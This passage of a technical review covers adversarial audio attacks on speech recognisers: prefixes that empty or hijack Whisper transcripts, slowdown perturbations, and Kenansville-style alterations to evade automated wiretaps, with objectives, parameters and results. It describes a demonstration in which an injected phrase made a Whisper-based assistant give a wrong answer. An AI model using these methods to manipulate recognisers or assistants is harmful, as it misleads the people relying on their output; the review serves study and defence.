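None of these experiments included a wake-word detector. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this for their own set-up, in which the language model received every sound directly. In a product that waits for a wake word, a small detector may still control whether the language model receives any sound, and the 2019 guitar music worked against that kind of detector. Wang and colleagues listed the music among published attacks in 2023 but did not report a new test, and there seems to have been none since. Nobody outside Amazon can therefore say with confidence whether the music would still stop an Echo from detecting its wake word.

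## Sounds that leave the transcript empty or slow the recogniser down

Most of the sounds described so far make a recogniser write the wrong words. Newer recognisers can also stop before writing anything, or keep writing long after the speech has ended. Both failures come from how these systems determine when a transcript is complete.

DeepSpeech makes one prediction for each frame of sound, so the length of the recording fixes the amount of work. Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, call this a static decoder and contrast it with the dynamic decoder of recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper first turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a table of numbers. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At step m it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

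P(y_m | x, y₀, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

Here x is the sound, y₀ stands for a few markers that set the language and the task, and the other y's are the tokens written so far. In greedy search, the simplest procedure, the decoder adds the most probable token to the transcript and repeats the calculation until it chooses a special end token.

The end token, which marks where the transcript stops, doesn't correspond to any spoken sound, and the model learns from examples where to put it. A sound that makes this token the most probable choice at the first step produces an empty transcript. If a sound instead keeps the token's probability low at every step, the decoder keeps generating text until it reaches the operator's limit.

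### A prefix that empties the transcript

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would cause the first failure when it came before any recording. Because this prefix ends before the speech begins, it doesn't have to overlap with the words as a universal perturbation does. The task is to choose the prefix a that maximises

P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x₁) · P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x₂) · … · P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x_J), with every sample of a no larger than 0.02

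where ⊕ joins two sounds end to end and x₁ to x_J are training clips, in this case a few thousand excerpts from audiobooks. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed. The optimiser adjusts only the 10,240 numbers that make up the prefix, which lasts 0.64 seconds and has at most 2% of the maximum amplitude a digital recording allows.

The muting attack needs to control only the first token, but that token is difficult to control. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that a standard targeted attack struggled against Whisper because the first token was particularly hard to push towards a chosen target, so they had to give it extra weight.

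Raina and colleagues computed a separate prefix for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on 2,939 audiobook clips that had played no part in the search. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. A random sound of the same length emptied none. These are the results for the four multilingual models:

| Model | Parameters | Audiobooks | Lowest of three other English collections | French to English | Korean to English |
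|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| Base | 74 million | 99.5% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 244 million | 98.7% | 93.5% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 769 million | 97.8% | 95.2% | 10.5% | 15.5% |

The prefix also worked well on the other English collections, which had new voices and subjects from TED talks, BBC programmes and short recordings by volunteers. In the last two columns, Whisper was translating, but the prefix had been found by a search on transcription alone. The attack still worked on the smallest model but mostly failed on the largest.

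The attack failed on only a few English clips, mainly long ones. On the medium model, the clips where it failed would normally have produced 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the others, and the prefix still cut their transcripts to 25 words. The researchers also found that the first token depended far more on the prefix than on the speech when the attack succeeded, and more on the speech when it failed.

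In all six pairings that the researchers tried, a prefix made for one Whisper model emptied none of the transcripts produced by another. They explain this by comparing where each model places the tokens in its vocabulary, with similar tokens close together. The neighbours of "boy" include "boys" in all four multilingual models. But the end token corresponds to no sound, so its neighbours vary between models, and include "pleasant" in the small model and "Everyone" in the medium one. A search on four English-only models at once produced a prefix that emptied at least 95% of transcripts on two of them and none on the other two.

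As with older recognisers, general transcription errors transfer between models more easily than empty transcripts do. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that clips altered using the small Whisper model also raised the error rates of the tiny and large models. Someone who doesn't know which recogniser is in use therefore has a better chance of garbling its transcript than of emptying it.

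Larger models that combine a speech encoder with a language model need a longer prefix. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, tried the method on Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech, both with about eight billion parameters. A 0.64-second prefix emptied almost no transcripts on either model. A 3.2-second prefix emptied all of them on Qwen2-Audio and 98.5% on Granite-Speech with greedy search. When Granite-Speech used beam search, the figure fell to 46%, probably because a candidate transcript that continued past the first step could still end up scoring higher than the empty one. Ma and colleagues also made prefixes meant to empty the transcripts only of speakers of one gender or one language.

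### Making the prefix shorter or quieter

Raina and colleagues expect their prefix to sound like static, but they report no listening test. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, asked how much less noticeable it could be. They also relaxed the goal. Their "partial suppression" no longer demands the end token at the first step but rewards a high probability for it anywhere in the first few steps:

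maximise the average of log P(y_t = end | a ⊕ x, y₀, …, y_{t−1}) over t = 1, …, T

where T is a small number of tokens. A transcript that breaks off after three words would then count as nearly as good as an empty one.

Their tests used TED talks and two English-only Whisper models, tiny and small. On the tiny model, the two goals led to the following shares of empty transcripts:

| Maximum amplitude (full scale = 1) | Length of the prefix | Original goal | Relaxed goal |
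|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.64 s | 100% | 96% |
| 0.0025 | 0.64 s | 74% | 43% |
| 0.00125 | 0.64 s | 4% | 9% |
| 0.005 | 0.4 s | 80% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 0.3 s | 38% | 88% |

The most useful result is in the first row, where the original method still worked perfectly on this model at a quarter of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues had used. The relaxed goal allowed a shorter prefix, but the table gives little evidence that it allowed a quieter one.

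Wong and Shen argue that it did, because the word error rate was still 97% at an amplitude of 0.00125. But the transcripts at that level kept about 90% of their usual length, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that works by ending them early. The error rates are also hard to interpret because the two models got more than a third of the words wrong even without an attack, while Raina and colleagues measured about 5% on a later collection of TED talks. On the small model, the search for a relaxed prefix did not converge. Most of the figures come from a single run on at most 250 clips, and Wong and Shen acknowledge that they can't tell which values are outliers.

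Inserting the sound half a second into the recording, instead of at the start, left 8% of transcripts empty on the small model and fewer than 1% on the tiny one, though results at other positions were erratic. A prefix computed for the start of a file may therefore fail in a live conversation, where the recogniser has often been running for a while before anyone speaks.

### Prefixes for live speech

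In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) designed a prefix, a sound of about a second, for use against recognisers that transcribe people as they talk. An outsider plays it through a loudspeaker just before someone speaks or during a pause, without knowing what the person will say or when they will start. To make the exact timing unimportant, the program added up to two seconds of silence before and after the prefix while searching for it. It also simulated room echoes, cheap loudspeakers and background noise.

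The attack has three versions:

- The prompted version puts a chosen phrase at the beginning of the transcript and leaves the speaker's real words after it.
- The targeted version replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. The recogniser writes the sentence and then the end token, so the real speech never appears.
- The untargeted version tries to ruin the transcript in any way it can.

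For the untargeted version, Liu and colleagues first tried to make the correct transcript improbable. This barely affected the two largest Whisper models, whose word error rates were 16% and 8%. They then ignored the text and searched for a prefix that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, much as Sadasivan and colleagues had done with noise. This raised the error rates on the same two models to 103% and 101%.

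Error rates were between 100% and 103% across all six Whisper models, and 151% and 181% on two versions of Meta's Omnilingual recogniser that generate text token by token. Many of the Whisper transcripts may have been empty, though Liu and colleagues don't report how many were. The Omnilingual recogniser must have added many words nobody had said.

All these untargeted results come from files passed directly to the recogniser. The widest test also used files passed this way. In it, the prompted version succeeded on an average of 97.6% of clips across 13 open models from four families. Some of those models use static decoders, so planting a phrase doesn't depend on the end token.

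Over the air, Liu and colleagues tested only the prompted and targeted versions, which succeeded in 91.5% and 89.5% of attempts on average. In an office and a studio apartment, a phone played recorded speech to a laptop. A second loudspeaker played the prefix 20 centimetres from the laptop for the prompted version and 10 centimetres for the targeted one. In a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour, success fell to between 73% and 83%. The attack also worked against the base Whisper model when five people, two of them with Chinese accents, talked freely.

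Since the targeted version depends on an early end token, it is the best evidence so far that a loudspeaker can cut a live transcript short. But placing a loudspeaker a hand's width from the microphone requires unusual access, and the attacker also needs the recogniser's parameters. The researchers used only English speech and did not test whether a prefix also works on commercial services.

In two demonstrations, false words in a transcript affected the output of other software. An open-source voice assistant built on Whisper received "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and it replied that the capital was Albuquerque. An open-source note-taker received the phrase "Next week's meeting is cancelled", which nobody had said, and included the cancellation in the meeting summary.

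During the first demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same sound and recorded only the real question, which is evidence that the prefix had no effect on Zoom's recogniser. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that people wouldn't notice the prefix, but a machine's transcript doesn't show what a listener would notice. They also asked 20 people to rate how natural the sounds were on a scale from 1 to 5. The prefixes, which imitated a phone notification or a car horn, scored 2.4 to 2.9, while real environmental sounds scored 4.1. The participants didn't know that any sound had been altered, but they evidently found the prefixes odd.

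### Recognisers that fail to stop

To prolong a transcript, an attacker has to push the end token's probability down. Haque and colleagues started with a recording x and looked for a small perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (1/n) · [p₁(end) + p₂(end) + … + p_n(end)]

where p_i(end) is the model's score for the end token at step i and c sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a long transcript. At the last step, where the end token would normally win, they also raised the runner-up so that the decoder would choose it and continue. Each extra token costs another pass through the decoder.

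The paper tests three open recognisers. On audiobook clips, Speech2Text normally wrote 22 tokens in 0.22 seconds. With the perturbation it wrote 1,001 tokens in 8.7 seconds, the source of the paper's headline figure of a 40-fold slowdown. Speech2Text2 took about 19 times as long as usual. Whisper was affected much less, with its output rising from 23 tokens to 43 and its time from 0.38 seconds to 0.64. Across three collections of speech, Whisper's average delay grew by 60% to 69%.

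The 40-fold figure also depends on the token limit the researchers chose. Speech2Text stopped at 1,001 tokens because that was the limit they set, although the longest transcript of an unaltered audiobook clip had only 85. At the same speed per token, a limit of 100 would have kept the slowdown to about fourfold. Haque and colleagues argue that the attack could also drain a device's battery, but they measured time and tokens, not energy use.

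Adversarial audio can also lengthen the answers of models that reply in speech. Cheng and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and their perturbations made 83% to 87% of answers reach that cap on three open models. The average answer grew from about 200 tokens to more than 900. The wording stayed close to normal and most of the added audio was silence, so a user would hear a reasonable reply broken up by long gaps. MP3 compression weakened the perturbations, and only 7% to 13% of them worked on a model other than the one they were made for.

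### Empty, wrong and slow transcripts compared

The experiments apply to different situations:

| Experiment | Effect | One sound for any speech? | Tested | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues; Wong and Shen; Ma and colleagues | Empty or shortened transcript | Yes | Over the line only | Transcription of recordings |
| Liu and colleagues, untargeted | Useless transcript | Yes | Over the line only | Transcription of recordings |
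| Liu and colleagues, prompted and targeted | False words | Yes | Over the line and over the air | Assistants and live note-takers |
| Haque and colleagues | Long, slow transcript | No | Over the line only | Shared transcription services |
| Cheng and colleagues | Long spoken answer | No | Over the line only | Services that answer uploaded speech |

An empty transcript gives a keyword search nothing to find, and a hurried reviewer might take the recording for silence. However, Raina and colleagues found that Whisper's built-in speech detector still registered speech in every clip that had been attacked to produce an empty transcript. An operator could therefore easily flag recordings that contain speech but produce no text, which would draw attention to the call the caller was trying to hide. If a voice assistant receives an empty command, the user will notice that nothing has happened and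 try again.

The length of a phone call also makes its transcript harder to empty. The audiobook clips in the Whisper tests lasted about six seconds on average. Whisper processes longer recordings in chunks of up to 30 seconds, so a single prefix would probably affect only the first chunk. The speaker also can't know where the later chunks begin.

Wrong transcripts are harder to catch than empty ones because they look like ordinary text. Nothing in the note-taker's summary showed that the cancelled meeting was made up, and someone who had missed the meeting would have had no reason to check. This makes planted words more dangerous than an empty transcript for people who rely on the text. Very garbled text is less likely to mislead readers because they can see that it makes no sense.

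Slow transcription mainly hurts whoever pays for the computing and the other customers waiting for the same machines. Because each perturbation fits only one recording, a bystander couldn't use the method, but an attacker could submit prepared files to a transcription service. The attacker would still need the parameters of the service's model or a perturbation that happens to transfer to it. The method would do little for a caller on a tapped line, because an eavesdropper who transcribes calls overnight can tolerate a delay. Haque and colleagues also don't report whether the prolonged transcripts still contained the right words.

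## Altering a phone call so that people understand it and machines do not

A caller can try to evade an automated wiretap by altering the speech before anyone intercepts it. In 2019 Abdullah and colleagues proposed a method for this, now called Kenansville after a town in Florida. When they altered a recording of the words "no evil", a speech recogniser transcribed it as "Kenansville".

The Kenansville attack removes some of the sound from speech, whereas most of the attacks described so far add a sound. Its hypothesis is that recognisers depend on faint parts of speech that people can do without. It exploits the early stages of a recogniser, which differ less between products than the neural networks that follow, so the caller doesn't need to know how the eavesdropper's model works.

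### Choosing what to remove

The program first splits a recording into components. One version uses the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a recording of N samples x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1} as a sum of waves:

f_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

The magnitude of f_k is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the length of the recording, and its angle gives the wave's timing. The program can rebuild the recording exactly from these numbers. If it first sets some of them to zero, the rebuilt recording lacks only those frequencies.

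Suppose a sound has four components with magnitudes 10, 6, 1 and 0.5. A component's energy is proportional to the square of its magnitude, so the total is 100 + 36 + 1 + 0.25 = 137.25. Dropping the two weakest removes half the components but only 1.25 / 137.25, or about 0.9%, of the energy. The original sound is about 20 decibels stronger than the part removed. Dropping the component of magnitude 6 as well would remove a total of 27% of the energy, which a listener would be much more likely to notice.

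The second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which compares overlapping stretches of the recording and finds the wave shapes that best account for them. These shapes therefore come from the recording itself, and each may mix several frequencies. The weakest shapes usually contain little more than noise, and the program discards them in the same way.

The program then looks for the smallest cut that causes an error. It sends the rebuilt sound to a recogniser and checks the transcript. If the transcript is still right, the program removes more components. If the transcript is wrong, it puts some back to improve the sound.

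Binary search avoids having to try thousands of possible cuts. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second has at most 16,000 components, which the program can rank from weakest to strongest. It tries the cut in the middle, uses the result to rule out half of the possibilities, and repeats this on the rest. Fourteen steps are enough for 16,000 possibilities. Abdullah and colleagues allowed up to 15 queries, enough for 32,768 possibilities, and stopped earlier if the search had settled. The method assumes that a deeper cut never helps the recogniser. If that is wrong for some word, the search still ends within the limit but may miss the smallest cut that works.

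The researchers argue that a recogniser learns to rely on sounds that people ignore because those sounds helped in training. The logarithm in feature extraction may also contribute, because it turns the gap between a faint sound and silence into a large difference in the features. In an analysis included in the 2019 preprint but not the published version, Abdullah and colleagues compared the activity inside DeepSpeech2 for original and altered words. The difference was largest in the early layers, which extract features from the sound, and shrank in later layers that use the context, but enough of it reached the output to change the transcript.

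### Tests on words and sentences

The researchers used six recognisers: Google's standard and telephone models, Facebook's Wit, two versions of DeepSpeech, and CMU Sphinx, an older system that relies mostly on other statistical methods. They began with recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and reported results for five of the six. Deep enough cuts made each of these five get at least 85% of the words wrong. Google's telephone model required the deepest cuts, perhaps because Google had trained it on noisy calls, and the first version of DeepSpeech required the shallowest.

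The 85% figure includes only altered words that the researchers considered intelligible. They judged intelligibility by mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the samples of the original and altered recordings. Their limit was the error that GSM compression adds on older mobile networks. They call this limit very cautious because ordinary calls often exceed it and people still understand them. But mean squared error doesn't measure intelligibility. Engineers design speech compression so that its errors are hard to hear, and a different change with the same mean squared error could make speech harder to understand.

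Two crude alternatives did worse. With white noise, Google's standard service got only 35% of words wrong, even though the estimated sound quality fell to 1.06 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Deleting random fragments of the recording caused errors on up to 71% of words, with a quality score of 1.7. The researchers give no score on this scale for Kenansville, so these results show that the alternatives are poor but not how much better Kenansville sounds.

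They then altered one speech sound at a time in sentences from TIMIT, a standard collection of American speech. They used 240 recordings by 24 people, containing about 7,600 speech sounds that lasted only 31 milliseconds on average. With every recogniser, the Fourier version worked best on vowels. Vowels are common and concentrate their energy at a few characteristic frequencies, so the researchers suspect that recognisers learn those patterns too rigidly. Singular spectrum analysis worked about equally well on all speech sounds, possibly because it doesn't remove specific frequencies.

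The average mean squared error in these tests was 0.0067. Abdullah and colleagues call this an order of magnitude less than the 0.0181 that a 4G call adds, but 0.0067 is more than a third of 0.0181.

Altering one sound often damaged other words too. With a change to a single sound in "greasy", Wit turned "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" into "nope". To measure the damage, the researchers counted how often each word occurred in the two transcripts and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts:

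cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

The result is 1 if the transcripts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. It averaged 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 and 0.7 for the two versions of DeepSpeech, and 0.78 for Google's standard model. In a ten-word sentence without repeated words, 0.36 corresponds to six or seven wrong words and 0.78 to about two. The researchers conclude that one altered sound makes Wit get the next seven words wrong and Google two of the next ten.

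However, this measure covers the whole sentence and ignores word order, so it can't show where the errors are. In some of the published examples, they come before the altered word. When the researchers altered a sound in the last word of "the emperor had a mean temper", Google transcribed the sentence as "syempre Hanuman Temple". When they altered "choreographer" in another sentence, Google got the two words after it right and the two before it wrong. This may be because a recogniser that compares several candidates for a whole phrase can revise earlier words. The errors clearly spread, but the claim that a caller needs to alter only every second to every fifth word is an extrapolation that the researchers didn't test on a conversation.

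Abdullah and colleagues also tried to hide who was speaking. They trained Microsoft's voice identification service on 20 people, with seven sentences from each, and tested it on three more sentences per person with one speech sound altered. An attempt succeeded if the service gave a different name than for the original. Altering vowels again worked most often, but this time singular spectrum analysis succeeded more often than the Fourier version. The researchers estimate that a caller would need to alter about one sound in every eight words for a good chance of success. An eavesdropper with a whole call could identify the speaker in many separate passages and choose the most frequent answer, which would make the caller's task harder. The researchers recommend a different version for each purpose and report no test in which one altered recording hid both the words and the voice.

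### Unknown recognisers and real telephone networks

Because the caller can't query the eavesdropper's recogniser, Abdullah and colleagues suggest running the search on a different recogniser that is hard to fool, then sending the altered audio over the line. In the published version, they call this a zero-query attack that works on unknown models "with high confidence". They wrote "reasonable confidence" in the preprint, which has the same transfer figures.

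The researchers obtained those figures without playing the samples for one recogniser to another. For each recogniser they took the 1,000 altered words that had fooled it and calculated the average mean squared error. They then assumed that a sample made for recogniser f would also fool recogniser g if its error was at least as large as the average for g:

P(f → g) = (number of f's samples with an error of at least the average for g) / 1,000

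By this method, words altered for Google's telephone model would fool the other four recognisers 42% to 87% of the time. Words altered for the first version of DeepSpeech, the easiest recogniser to fool, would fool the others only 3% to 31% of the time.

The formula is a poor substitute for a test, though it is reasonable to expect a heavier cut to transfer better. Some words need a much deeper cut than others, so a sample with above-average distortion can still fail. The formula can also underestimate success. Every sample made for a recogniser fools that recogniser by definition, and the researchers' table correctly gives 100% for these cases. The formula would give a lower figure, because some samples fall below the average unless all are equal. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and these experiments do not directly support the claim that the attack works on any unknown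 recogniser.

A related attack gives some reason to think that transfer is possible. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) studies the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Its attack, Yeehaw Junction, removes components of the sound, clips it and adds noise. The attack's reported success rates ranged from 31% to 97% on a commercial recogniser other than the one it was computed for. These were puzzle recordings, which don't need to sound natural, and a caller can't count on the same results with Kenansville.

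In a more direct telephone test, the researchers sent altered recordings that had already worked over AT&T's 4G network and the internet to an iPhone, then ran the received audio through the recognisers. More errors survived from the Fourier version than from singular spectrum analysis, probably because compression removed some of the finer changes. Wit and DeepSpeech recovered from the Fourier version more consistently than the other recognisers did. The researchers don't report how many unaltered words the recognisers got wrong after being sent the same way, so the network may have caused some of the errors.

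The full search is hard to run during a live call because the program would have to hold back each word while it waited for up to 15 transcripts. Jin and colleagues consider query-based methods impractical for live conversation for this reason. A fixed cut avoids the search. Abdullah and colleagues used one in their tests of spreading errors, where they removed half of the components of one speech sound. They cite a measurement of half a millisecond for a Fourier transform of 4,096 samples on an Android phone, but at 16,000 samples per second the phone has to wait about a quarter of a second for the samples to arrive. If the program alters only certain sounds, it also has to find them first. The researchers didn't time the complete process.

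### What people understood

To test whether people could understand the altered speech, Abdullah and colleagues recruited 89 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each received an automated phone call that played a recorded conversation about a minute long, and typed out what they heard. The researchers didn't tell participants that parts of the conversation had been altered. Removing incomplete and repeated attempts left 61 people.

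The researchers judged 11% of the transcripts incorrect, mostly because sentences were missing from the beginning, and found no misheard words. But this count didn't distinguish altered passages from unaltered ones, so they also compared the two. A passage counted as correct only if the speech sounds in the participant's version matched the original exactly. Accuracy was 98% for unaltered speech and 90% for altered speech, with p = 0.024, which was above the 0.01 significance threshold the researchers had set. They concluded that their changes "create no obstacle for human comprehension".

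That conclusion is too strong. A strict significance threshold reduces the risk of claiming a difference that isn't there, but it also makes a real difference easier to miss, which favoured the researchers because they hoped to find none. A non-significant result also doesn't show that two things are equal. The study was rather small for this purpose, and its figures are compatible with a loss of between almost nothing and about 15 percentage points.

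The evidence that the alteration harms comprehension is also weak. The reported averages and test statistic are consistent with five of the 61 people getting only the altered passage wrong and nobody getting only the unaltered passage wrong. An exact test for paired results then gives p = 0.06. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table lists 56 correct answers out of 61 for an altered male voice and 61 out of 61 for an altered female voice, which would average 96%, not the 90% the paper reports.

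Most people evidently understood a conversation in which some words had been altered, but they could guess any unclear words from the ones around them. That would be harder in a call where the program altered every word. The machine's transcripts also kept some of the content. In one test example, "I am really sorry to hear that" became "I am relief for you to hear that".

### Later tests on stronger recognisers

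Independent researchers later found the attack much less effective. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tried the Fourier version on seven newer recognisers, using clear audiobook recordings. Error rates hardly rose as long as the speech was more than 20 decibels stronger than the part removed. When the attack removed more, people could easily hear the damage.

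Twenty decibels means removing 1% of the energy, roughly the cut in the example with four components. Olivier and Raj treat this as the approximate limit for distortion that doesn't interfere with comprehension. They note that the recordings Abdullah and colleagues published were of lower quality than the audiobooks, and suggest that the attack may work best on speech that is already difficult for a machine to recognise. A bad phone line could therefore help the caller, but it would also make the speech harder for the other person to understand.

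*DistriBlock* (2023), a study of how to detect adversarial audio, found similar results with Kenansville at 25, 15 and 10 decibels, which correspond to removing about 0.3%, 3% and 10% of the energy. Only the 10% cut raised the error rate enough to count as a genuine threat.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Kenansville on recognisers from 2025 or 2026. In other experiments, newer systems coped better with noise than those of 2019, so the attack would probably succeed less often on current systems than it did originally. Abdullah and colleagues expected future models to be similar enough to the ones they tested that the attack would still work. The results from 2022 and 2023 are evidence against that, at least for cuts that listeners would barely notice.

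### A repeating sound that hides the topic

Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020), in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, took the other approach and added a sound to the call. They wanted to hide what a conversation was about, not who was speaking, and didn't test voice identification. In their scenario, the eavesdropper's recogniser transcribes every call, a second program extracts the topics from the transcript, and a person listens to a call only if the program finds a topic of interest with high confidence.

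The sound is a universal perturbation three seconds long that repeats for as long as the call lasts. To make it work wherever it falls in the speech, the researchers trained it on nine-second clips in which it played three times. If δ is the sound, δᵏ the same sound repeated k times, and M the recogniser, they minimised

c · ‖δ‖ − L(M(x), M(x + δᵏ)), with every sample of δ no larger than λ

Here L measures how far the new transcript is from the original, and c and λ limit the perturbation's loudness, much as in Neekhara and colleagues' search. The researchers also found that multiplying a finished perturbation by a constant to make it louder or quieter gave nearly the same results as computing one for that volume. A speaker could therefore adjust the perturbation's volume during a call.

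The researchers tested 60 debate speeches by ten people, using an early version of DeepSpeech as the recogniser and a commercial service, TextRazor, to identify the topics. When they added a perturbation whose peaks were about 1% of the maximum amplitude directly to the files, TextRazor did not confidently identify any original topic in any speech.

They then built a version for real calls. A small device attached to the microphone added the sound before the speech reached the computer. If the computer did this itself, spyware could record the clean speech or compare the two versions. A loudspeaker played the speeches to the device, and the recogniser transcribed the audio both at the speaker's computer and after it had travelled through Skype. An eavesdropper's confidence threshold affects the results, so the researchers tried several. TextRazor found at least one of the original topics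 in this many of the 60 speeches:

| Where the eavesdropper listened | Confidence of at least 0.95 | Confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At the speaker's computer | 4 | 6 |
| At the listener's computer, after Skype | 12 | 21 |

Skype's compression apparently removed part of the perturbation. Someone who taps the connection would also receive compressed audio, so the second row is more relevant to wiretapping. The first row applies to spyware on the speaker's computer.

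The results also depended heavily on the speaker. For three of the ten speakers, TextRazor found no original topic with a confidence of 0.8 or more in any speech. For another speaker, it found such a topic in seven of eight speeches at the listener's end. Longer speeches tended to reveal more.

Mathov and colleagues compared their sound with two kinds of random noise. They took the ten highest-ranked topics from each clean recording and counted how many were still in the top ten after the change:

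| Call | Perturbation | Random noise, two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Skype, speaker's end | 10% | 36% and 38% |
| Skype, listener's end | 20% | 42% and 32% |
| Zoom, listener's end | 19% | 30% and 28% |
| Slack, listener's end | 18% | 34% and 33% |
| Google Meet, listener's end | 23% | 35% and 30% |

On Skype, Zoom and Slack, the random noise was quieter than the perturbation when it reached the listener, which exaggerates the perturbation's benefit. At the speaker's end the two were equally loud, and on Google Meet the random noise was slightly louder. The perturbation still did better in both cases, so loudness can't be the whole explanation.

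A listener would hear the perturbation. At the speaker's end, the speech was less than 17 decibels stronger than the perturbation, so the perturbation had about 15% of the speech's amplitude. This exceeds Olivier and Raj's rough limit for distortion. Mathov and colleagues argue that the other person will accept some noise for the sake of privacy, but they report no listening test.

The assumption that helps the speaker most is that they know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses. Mathov and colleagues describe their eavesdropper as highly privileged and argue that a method that works in this scenario will also work in easier ones. The eavesdropper does have good access to the audio, but knowing the recogniser makes the speaker's task much easier. The paper tests only the recogniser used to compute the perturbation. The researchers also found that an eavesdropper who has a short stretch of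 the call without speech can use ordinary noise cancellation to remove most of the perturbation's effect. They suggest playing the perturbation only while the caller is speaking, so that the eavesdropper never gets a clean sample of it.

### How much error defeats a keyword search

The caller has to hide every sensitive word, while the eavesdropper needs to find only one. Suppose each mention of a keyword has a probability p of surviving in the transcript and the mentions are independent. The probability that at least one of n mentions survives is

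1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, the method spoils 80% of mentions, which sounds like good protection. But with five mentions, the search finds the call with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The table gives the chance of detection for other cases:

| Chance that a mention survives | 1 mention | 5 mentions | 10 mentions | 20 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
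| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

In 2019, Kenansville caused machines to mistranscribe at least 85% of isolated words. If all the words in a call were equally vulnerable, a wiretapping system would still have up to a 56% chance of detecting a keyword spoken five times. To keep that risk below 10%, the method would have to cause mistranscription of about 98% of the mentions.

The mentions in a real call aren't independent, because the same person says the same word in much the same way, and a recogniser that gets it wrong once will probably do so again. If the recogniser gets either all five mentions right or all five wrong, the chance of detection stays at 20%. The true figure for p = 0.2 is probably between 20% and 67%. But an eavesdropper usually searches for many words at once, and each additional word is another chance to find the call.

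The word error rate doesn't give p directly. A recogniser that adds a wrong word after every correct one has a word error rate of 100%, but its transcript still contains every keyword. To find out whether a method defeats keyword search, researchers need to run a keyword search, much as Mathov and colleagues tested their sound with a topic detector.

Wrong words in a transcript can also reveal what was said. *Attacks as Defenses* reports that some of the errors Kenansville causes sound like the original words, and Abdullah and colleagues noticed the same. An eavesdropper who searches by sound could still find those words, and the NSA documents from 2015 mention searchable phonetic representations of calls. Cutting more from the audio makes the errors sound less like the original words or leaves the transcript empty. In one experiment with heavily altered sentences, Google's service returned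 no text for 20% of them. But larger cuts are easier to hear, and empty transcripts are easy to flag.

All of this protects only one side of the conversation. If the other person repeats the keyword without protection, it still appears in the transcript. Mathov and colleagues point out that each participant would need their own device.

### Dissidents and lawful wiretaps

In the preprint, Abdullah and colleagues present Kenansville as a tool for dissidents and call it a first line of defence against mass surveillance by governments. The published version reports the same main experiments but replaces the dissident with an "adversary". The change makes the paper suit readers who want to protect a speech recogniser instead of those who want to escape one.

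A suspect whose phone the police are tapping under a warrant could use the same method. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge that mass surveillance can help prevent crime and terrorism, but they object that it requires collecting innocent people's conversations without their knowledge, and that business rivals and terrorist groups can use the technology to spy.

These methods arguably interfere more with mass surveillance than with a targeted wiretap, where investigators can listen to the calls themselves. If the methods worked reliably, their main effect would be to prevent searches of everyone's calls at once.

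The argument has limits, because lawful monitoring can also be automated, as it is in some jails. A prisoner usually cannot run software on the jail's telephone, but the person outside could alter their half of the conversation. In a large investigation or an emergency, even a few hours' delay before someone listens to the right recording could matter.

Mathov and colleagues propose that many people use their method routinely, so that an altered call no longer stands out. This would help a dissident, whose altered call could otherwise attract attention among millions of ordinary ones. It would also make criminals who use the method harder to notice.

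The dissident bears most of the risk if the method fails. Someone who speaks more freely because they trust the alteration may be worse off than someone who avoids the subject. An end-to-end encrypted call is safer when available, because a person tapping the connection receives no usable speech and the listener hears no added noise. Altered speech is mainly useful when the caller has to use an ordinary telephone line or fears that spyware has reached the computer.

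## Disguising live speech before it is sent

A caller who wants to disguise a live conversation usually doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses and can't test recordings on it. The software has to alter each stretch of speech within a fraction of a second and keep it intelligible to the listener. Neither Kenansville's query-based search nor the repeating sound that Mathov and colleagues computed for a known recogniser meets all these requirements.

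Jin and colleagues designed AudioShield for these conditions. The program takes the sound from the microphone, alters it and passes it to the calling app through a virtual microphone, which the app treats like a real one. An eavesdropper who copies the call from the network or a company's server gets only the altered speech. The program can run on the caller's device or as a cloud service, but using the cloud service means trusting one more company with the unaltered speech.

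### Altering a code instead of the sound

Older universal perturbations are sounds that a program adds to the speech, so listeners hear them as noise. AudioShield instead uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder E turns a recording into a table of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder D turns such a code back into sound. AudioShield changes the code in between:

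x' = D(E(x) + δ)

Here x is the original speech, δ is the perturbation, and x' is the altered speech. Since δ is the same whatever the caller says, the program only has to run the two networks once for each stretch of sound. The decoder has learned to produce speech, so a changed code tends to come out as distorted speech rather than speech with noise on top.

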